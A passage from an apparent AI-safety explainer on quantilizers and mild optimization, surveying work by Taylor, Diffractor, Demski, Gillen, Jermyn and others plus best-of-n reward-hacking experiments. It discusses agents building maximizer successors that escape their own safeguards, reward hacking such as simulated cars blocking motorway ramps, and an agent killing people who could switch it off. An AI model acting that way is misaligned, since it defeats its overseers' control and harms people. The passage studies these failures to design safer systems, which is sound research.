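Taylor replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If building a maximizer has a probability of one in a billion under γ, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in ten million, however high the maximizer would score. Taylor needs no separate theorem for this, because the hidden cost of building the maximizer includes any harm it does.

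Repetition weakens the reply. If the agent makes a million separate decisions, and γ gives the same one-in-a-billion probability of building a maximizer each time, the chance of building one at some point under γ is about one in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer can make this up to 100 times as likely at each decision, which raises the overall chance to almost 10%. Quantilizing once over whole policies does not lower that limit, because it can also multiply the one-in-1,000 chance by up to 100.

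The reply is also much weaker when γ comes from programmers, who routinely write optimizers, such as a route planner that finds the shortest path or a script that tries a thousand settings and keeps the best. Suppose such programs account for 2% of actions under γ. If they score well on the proxy, they would probably fill the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer would then write an optimizer every time.

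The cost bound still holds in this case. If one action in 10,000 under γ produces a dangerous optimizer, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with a probability of at most 1%. But a record of programmers' work may misrepresent the danger. A line of code that keeps the highest-scoring candidate is harmless when the candidates are delivery routes, but it might not be when they are plans that a powerful AI system has generated. A designer who treats both as the same ordinary action will underestimate the average hidden cost of γ when the agent acts instead of a programmer.

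Arbital suggests counting the optimizing power of anything an agent builds toward the agent's own. Building an equally mild successor could then count as mild, while building a maximizer would not. A quantilizer has no such rule, so it avoids building maximizers only to the extent that such actions are rare under the base distribution γ.

### The tiling objection

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizing would "tile". A decision procedure tiles if an agent that uses it passes it on to its successors, which pass it on in turn. They see no special reason for a quantilizer to preserve its procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents.

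For example, suppose γ gives a 1% probability to building a quantilizer, 1% to building a maximizer and 98% to ordinary work. Building the maximizer ranks first because it would earn the most proxy utility, so a 0.01-quantilizer always does it. If building the quantilizer ranks second, a 0.02-quantilizer builds each half the time. The procedure gives no preference to a successor for being a quantilizer. If γ never builds either, the agent won't either, but then it also can't improve itself this way.

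Trust in successors is a difficult problem for other designs too. An agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's judgement in general terms. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, theorists had results on such trust only for limited procedures, such as satisficers aiming at a threshold.

### Why a maximizer gives up randomizing

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, sets out a more general argument that any agent that randomizes will eventually stop randomizing, and then presents a way around it.

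For an agent with an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal. *Infrafunctions Proofs*, the accompanying set of proofs, proves this in a few lines. If the mixture gives some probability to an option worse than another, moving that probability to the better option raises the average utility, so the original mixture was not optimal.

In the earlier four-trade example, trade A has an expected profit of 10 and trade B has 6, so an even mixture averages 8. An agent that cares only about expected profit would do better to make trade A every time, so if it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove the random step. It would have no such reason to remove a random choice among equally good options, but quantilizing includes worse ones by design.

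### Planning for the worst nearby goal

Diffractor's solution is to replace the agent's single utility function with a set of them. The agent judges each plan by whichever function in the set gives that plan the lowest expected utility. Diffractor calls such a goal an infrafunction.

For a quantilizer, the set contains every utility function that is close to the proxy on average under γ. Write U for the proxy and V for a possible true utility. The set contains every V for which

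Σ γ(a)·|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. The agent treats its written goal as a damaged copy of the true one and believes nothing else about the damage. As in Taylor's game, the rarest actions under γ could be the most overrated.

In the four-trade example, trades A and B have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 under γ. With ε at 0.5, the agent compares three plans like this:

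| Plan | Expected profit | Largest possible loss from a wrong goal | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 | 0 |
| Always B | 6 | 0.5 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.3 | about 2.7 |
| A with probability 1/4, B with probability 3/4 | 7 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 4.5 |

A 0.2-quantilizer uses this mixture, which beats both fixed choices. If the agent rewrote itself to make trade A every time, its guaranteed result would fall from 4.5 to 0, which is worse by its own standard. So it has a reason to keep randomizing, even if it becomes more intelligent.

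Taylor and Kosoy had already shown that quantilizing is the best response to this kind of uncertainty. Diffractor generalized the result by varying how the agent measures closeness between goals. For example, suppose an action has a probability of one in a million under γ, and ε is 0.01. If the agent measures closeness by the average error, as above, the action could be up to 10,000 units worse than it looks. If the agent uses the square root of the average squared error, the action could be up to 10 units worse. If no single error may exceed ε, the action could be up to 0.01 units worse.

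The agent can safely optimize harder when large errors on rare actions are more tightly limited. Under the squared measure, the best plan still starts from γ and discards actions below a threshold, but it raises the probability of each remaining action in proportion to how far its utility exceeds the threshold. If no single error can exceed ε, the agent takes the best action that γ gives any probability.

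### What the agent would have done elsewhere

An agent also needs to keep its goal as it learns more. Diffractor proved a dynamic consistency theorem that gives the agent a way to update its infrafunction after any series of observations. Acting on the updated infrafunction does at least as well, judged from the start, as switching to any other utility function or infrafunction.

The drawback is that the correct update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently, which Diffractor calls undesirable. This dependence comes from judging a whole policy by its worst case.

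Suppose an agent does not know whether its owner wants apples or pears, and a coin toss decides which orchard it visits. After tails, it will bring back 10 apples. After heads, it can bring back either 10 pears or 6 of each fruit. Averaged across the two outcomes of the toss, choosing pears after heads gives 5 apples and 5 pears, so the worst case is 5, while choosing the mixed basket gives 8 apples and 3 pears, so the worst case is 3. The mixed basket seems safer if the agent looks only at what happens after heads, because it contains 6 of whichever fruit the owner wants, but this ignores the apples the agent would bring back after tails.

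If the agent would instead bring back 6 of each fruit after tails, the mixed basket is also the better choice after heads. The agent therefore cannot decide what to do after heads unless it knows its policy for tails. An agent with a long history would have to keep track of what it would have done in a very large number of situations that never happened.

### Does the closeness assumption do most of the work?

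One commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* welcomed infrafunctions as a description of mild goals but argued that Diffractor had hidden most of the difficulty in the assumption that the proxy is close to the true goal under γ. With that assumption, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses its whole policy once is already stable in the sense that matters for safety. If its policy built an optimizer with terrible results, either that policy was very rare under γ or the assumption was false.

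The reader also doubted that dynamic consistency was the right test. Dynamic consistency gives the agent a reason to keep its goal whatever it observes, but safety requires that the agent almost never follow a plan that gets around its own safeguard, for instance by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize.

The hard part, on this view, is making the assumption true. Simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from the rest, so the ones that do may dominate the top of the ranking. Suppose 1% of policies under γ create an optimizer, and each is 1,000 units worse than the proxy indicates. The average error is then at least 10. If the designer has set ε at 0.01, the agent calculates that these policies can be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1 unit, worse than the proxy indicates. It may therefore choose one of them even though it follows its procedure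 correctly.

The same reader thought infrafunctions could help with this problem. A designer could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and policies, and let the worst case become much worse whenever a plan crosses one. The agent could then work out during planning that creating a particular optimizer is dangerous, without considering almost every policy in advance. This would work if the agent treated its successors' actions like its own, or if their effects crossed a boundary. An agent that randomizes because it plans for the worst case would also have a reason to build successors that do the same.

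If these boundaries apply to events in the world, the agent has an incentive to stop people from doing anything that would lead to unfamiliar situations. If they apply only to the agent's own policies, most of that incentive disappears, but they also help much less in judging successors.

A second commenter tried to defend the assumption by suggesting that every quantilizer might be stable, since a quantilizer behaves as if it believed its proxy is close to the true goal. The commenter then found a counterexample, a γ that always changes the agent into something other than a quantilizer. The first reader agreed that it was wrong to simply assume the proxy is close to the true goal.

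They also disagreed about what γ should be. The second commenter had in mind what people do through a particular computer interface. People are not quantilizers, so their actions would not include ceasing to be one, though they might include building a successor. The first commenter asked how anyone could know that such a source of behaviour was safe without running it many times, including its most dangerous actions. The first commenter also thought that restricting γ to behaviour known to be safe would limit the agent's abilities too much.

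The trading example shows that quantilizing at every step does not in general give the same behaviour as planning for the worst case over a whole episode, a question the second commenter left open. The agent that quantilizes at every step makes 20 large purchases, while the one that samples from the top tenth of whole policies averages 4.6. Diffractor's argument for stability therefore supports quantilizing over whole policies, but an agent that quantilizes step by step could still have a reason to change.

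Another commenter was uneasy about relying on a worst case, since looking for the worst possibility is itself a form of maximizing, and suggested judging plans by the worst 10% of possible goals instead. Diffractor's framework allows other ways of combining goals. For example, an agent could multiply the expected utilities of two goals and take the square root. A choice that gives 10 to one goal and 0 to the other then scores 0. A 50/50 mix of that choice and its reverse gives each goal an expected utility of 5 and scores 5, so the agent again prefers to randomize.

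### Letting feedback revise the distribution

If the safety of successors depends so heavily on γ, an agent might be more reliable if people's feedback could correct γ over time. Demski attempts this with recursive quantilizers, in which selected question-answering systems propose the distribution and scoring method for the next round. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, human feedback always controls the first round, so people can rule out systems that behave badly or fail to penalize bad behaviour in others. Later rounds may interpret the same feedback less literally. No system judges itself, because the scoring method comes from a separately sampled system.

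If the initial distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and each round applies a 0.1-quantilizer to the output of the last, the upper bound on that chance rises tenfold every round. After six rounds it reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk. Random choices can also cause values to drift. A poor scoring method may select a poor system, which then supplies a poor distribution or scoring method to the next round, and nothing guarantees that later rounds will correct the error.

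Demski saw one way the total risk might stay small. If each round greatly improved the system's ability to recognize catastrophes, the added risk could shrink quickly enough. For instance, if the first round carried a risk of one in 100,000 and each later round carried a tenth of the risk of the one before it, the total would never exceed about 1.1 in 100,000. But Demski had no argument that the improvement would be that fast.

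## How much capability quantilizing can add

Developers are likely to choose a quantilizer over a maximizer only if it performs nearly as well. Halving q doubles the cost bound, so the design's value depends on how much performance improves as q falls.

### Selection measured in bits

Cutting a set of candidates in half takes one bit of selection, so a q-quantilizer applies log2(1/q) bits. That is about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at q = 0.000001. Jeremy Gillen also measures optimization this way in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). If γ describes what people do, a 0.001-quantilizer is very roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand.

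In 2021 a critic argued that a quantilizer is therefore little more than a perfect optimizer that may output only log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. The argument assumes that γ picks strategies at random, and that a strategy n bits long makes up about 2^(−n) of γ. It runs in both directions:

1. Take the best strategy that n bits can specify. Since it makes up about 2^(−n) of γ, everything in the top 2^(−n) of γ is at least as good. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) therefore does at least as well as the optimizer.
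2. Now fix a program that lists random strategies in a set order. One of the first 2^n or so will probably be in the top 2^(−n). The optimizer can name that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

The critic judged quantilizers a failure because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were not satisfied with the idea.

Others replied that the value of a few bits depends on γ. If γ consists of random motor commands, a humanoid robot will almost always twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to make coffee. If γ instead consists of people's attempts to steer the robot with a joystick, and half of those attempts succeed, then the top quarter are all successes. A 0.25-quantilizer would therefore make coffee every time with only two bits of selection.

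Further bits of optimization may add less. If the quality of expert plans follows a bell curve, the top 1% of plans average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth average about 5. Going from the top 1% to the top millionth less than doubles the gain but raises the factor in the cost bound from 100 to 1,000,000. But if one expert plan in 200 contains a breakthrough that the proxy can detect, a 0.005-quantilizer would find one every time.

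### Quantilizing a generative model

One possible source of expert plans is a generative model, which learns to imitate human writing. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) describes a simple way to quantilize one. The developer asks the model to write as a good person explaining how they would carry out a task, draws 1/q answers, and keeps the best.

Jermyn doubts that this helps much. A single answer is about as safe and as capable as a person's, so it is very unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world but just as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. To get more capability, the developer can ask for an extremely capable person or draw more answers, but both produce outputs further from what ordinary good people do. The best of many simulated biologists might be more capable than any living one, and might invent something that makes engineered pandemics more likely.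 Or the model might be simulating a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist.

The sampling also takes a lot of compute. It takes about 100 answers to get 6.6 bits and a million to get 20, because each further bit doubles the number of answers needed. Jermyn expects developers to gain more by building larger models and training them for longer. He could not see how Taylor's targeted impact would ease the trade-off between power and safety, as it was meant to, since it seemed to lead to the same algorithm.

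One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, such as reinforcement learners, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. They are not meant to make generative models safer. The reader worried less about the trade-off than about unsafe training distributions. Developers might avoid the extra sampling by training a second model on the selected answers, but that model would be another imitator, with the small errors that worried Cohen and colleagues.

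Another reader pointed out that if the training data include scores, a developer can ask the model for an output in the top 5%. Feeding the outputs back into training would raise the standard over time. The guarantee would weaken as it did for Demski's recursive quantilizers: if each round selects the top 5% of the previous round's outputs, the factor in the cost bound reaches 3.2 million after five rounds. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for a superhuman model directly, but not very comforting, because a series of small steps could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

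### Best-of-n sampling

Jermyn's procedure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers widely use it with language models, and it is the practical method most similar to quantilizing.

Best-of-10 has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. It can select an output only if at least one of the ten draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most 10 times the output's probability under γ.

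The quantilizer scores higher on average under that bound, as the optimality theorem implies. It always returns an output from the top tenth, so its average percentile is 95. For best-of-10 the average is about 91, because 35% of the time none of the ten draws reaches the top tenth. The two methods are almost equally likely to return an output from the top 1%, with probabilities of 10% for the quantilizer and 9.6% for best-of-10. If only the highest scores are misleading, both methods are about equally exposed, so experiments on best-of-n are informative about quantilizers too.

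A developer who wants something closer to a quantilizer can draw 1,000 outputs and pick one at random from the best 100. This keeps the cap of 10 and raises the average percentile to 95, but it takes 100 times as many draws. If the developer already knows the cutoff score for the top tenth, they can draw until an output reaches it, which takes 10 draws on average.

### What happens to quality as n grows

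In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n on questions with known answers. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew samples from that pool. As the proxy, they used four reward models, which are trained to score responses. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single draw for the language model Mistral-7B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH).

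| Test and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best of 8,192 | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| GSM8K, cautious method | +4% | +25% | +57% | +53% |
| MATH, best of 8,192 | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |
| MATH, cautious method | +10% | +46% | +130% | +91% |

Choosing the best of 8,192 responses applies 13 bits of selection. On MATH, this much selection cut accuracy by a fifth with the smallest reward model and more than doubled it with a better one. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the selection will be.

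Huang and colleagues also prove that reward errors can limit best-of-n. If the reward model's average squared error on responses from the base model is ε², the possible loss from choosing overrated responses grows like √(n·ε²). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.01, this term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range, at n = 10,000. But if n is small, the sample may not contain a good response.

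The cautious method in the table follows the rule Diffractor derived for squared errors. It drops low-scoring responses and favours the higher scores among the rest. It prevented the losses with the weakest reward model, but with the two strongest it usually gained slightly less than best-of-n. The comparison favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its caution but fixed n at 8,192. Best-of-n performed about as well when n was well chosen.

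Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and constructed the scores so that proxy and true quality agreed except at the top, where true quality fell as the proxy rose. With only the top 5% misleading, a softer selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50. With 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in the misleading top 5%, and best-of-n then returns such a response.

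In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality. In some versions, they made a quarter of the preference labels wrong. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose with n and then fell. In others, selecting by proxy score lowered true quality throughout, so it was best not to select. They could find a good setting by comparing proxy scores with true ones, but this requires a sample of true scores.

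### How far an agent can safely move from its base

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for any policy, given the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a base policy. The guarantee weakens as the new policy moves away from the base, which they measure by the chi-squared divergence. For a q-quantilizer making a single choice, that divergence is 1/q − 1. With all gains in standard deviations, the result becomes

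true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1))).

Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.9, which is a very good proxy.

| q | Average proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

The worst-case guarantee is best near q = 0.2, which is only about 2.3 bits of selection. But if the proxy's errors also followed a bell curve and were no worse at the top, the 0.01-quantilizer would gain about 2.4 standard deviations.

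Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training agents on flawed proxies in five simulated settings, with and without a penalty for moving away from a base policy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Without the penalty, the agent made self-driving cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

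A penalty on the chi-squared divergence in the states and actions the agent visited prevented this. The agent still improved on the base policy by about 84% as much as an agent trained on the true reward. The figure was 86% in a simulation of insulin dosing, but only 11% in one of pandemic policy. A more common penalty, which compares only the choices in each state, gave no improvement over the base policy in either of these two simulations. In the insulin simulation, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels.

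The language-model test gave a smaller gain. The base model's true reward was 16.37, and unrestricted training on the proxy reduced it to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty gave 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Both penalties were set to the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not normally measure.

### Setting q from the quality of the proxy

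Gillen's proposal, soft optimization, tries to let the agent optimize as strongly as the proxy's accuracy justifies. The designer tests the proxy on held-out examples and calculates an upper limit on its average error under γ. The cost bound restricts how much selection can raise that limit. The agent then plans for the worst utility function consistent with the limit, much as it would with an infrafunction.

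Gillen acknowledges that Taylor had already proved a similar result for a simpler measure of error. With Gillen's measure, the best policy sometimes leaves out the highest-ranked options because their estimated value is too uncertain, so it is not always a quantilizer.

A loose error limit would waste capability. Gillen mentions an image classifier with an estimated error of 1.8%, but theory could guarantee only that the error was below about 16%. If a designer set q in proportion to the guaranteed limit, q would be about nine times larger than necessary, and the agent would lose about three bits of selection. Testing on fresh examples can give a tighter limit, but only for situations like those in the test.

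One commenter objected that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the question is which worst case matches the danger. Another warned, much as *Embedded Agency* does, that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization. Gillen agreed, but hoped they would be less tempted to change a q derived from evidence than one chosen by hand.

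### Targets and explicit safety criteria

Jobst Heitzig's aspiration-based designs give an agent targets to meet instead of a quantity to maximize. *Aspiration-based designs: Outlook* gives the example of a shopping task that specifies how many apples to buy and a spending limit. Many plans would usually meet such targets, and the project uses explicit safety criteria to choose among them. One candidate criterion is to prefer plans that give the agent less power and fewer resources at each step.

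The project's case against choosing at random is that sampling whole policies may be impractical for long tasks, and that unsafe plans may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. The second objection is strongest against a uniform distribution, and much weaker if γ comes from careful people. Explicit criteria may also be impractical, because even counting the states an agent could reach may take too much computation.

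A commenter on the project called quantilization a dead end, arguing that the underlying problem is conflict between goals, not maximizing. Even if an agent wants only a few trillion paperclips, the surest way to get them might still be to kill the people who could switch it off. The cost bound partly addresses this objection, because such killing should be extremely rare under γ. But people almost never make trillions of paperclips either, so the task would require a very small q. The project's reply was that a system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and that people might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

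### Training a quantilizer

A more recent proposal leaves the agent a maximizer but changes what it values. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) suggest training AI systems so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them than the last. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it had bad goals, it might also accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion.

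The research organization Forethought published the proposal, and a reader of its newsletter brought up Taylor's paper. One of the two people who wrote the proposal replied that quantilizers were similar in spirit, that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

A developer can already approximate a quantilizer by sampling from a language model and selecting among its outputs. One forum commenter thought this would be easy but expected it to perform too poorly. Training an agent to quantilize when it makes its own plans is harder. Gillen describes a suitable objective, which rewards the agent for choosing plans in the top fraction and penalizes its KL divergence from γ. The exact solution is a quantilizer, but the objective would give an infinite penalty to any plan outside the top fraction, so training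 would need a smoother approximation. It would also need a fast way to tell how a plan ranks against the rest of γ, and Gillen asked readers for suggestions.
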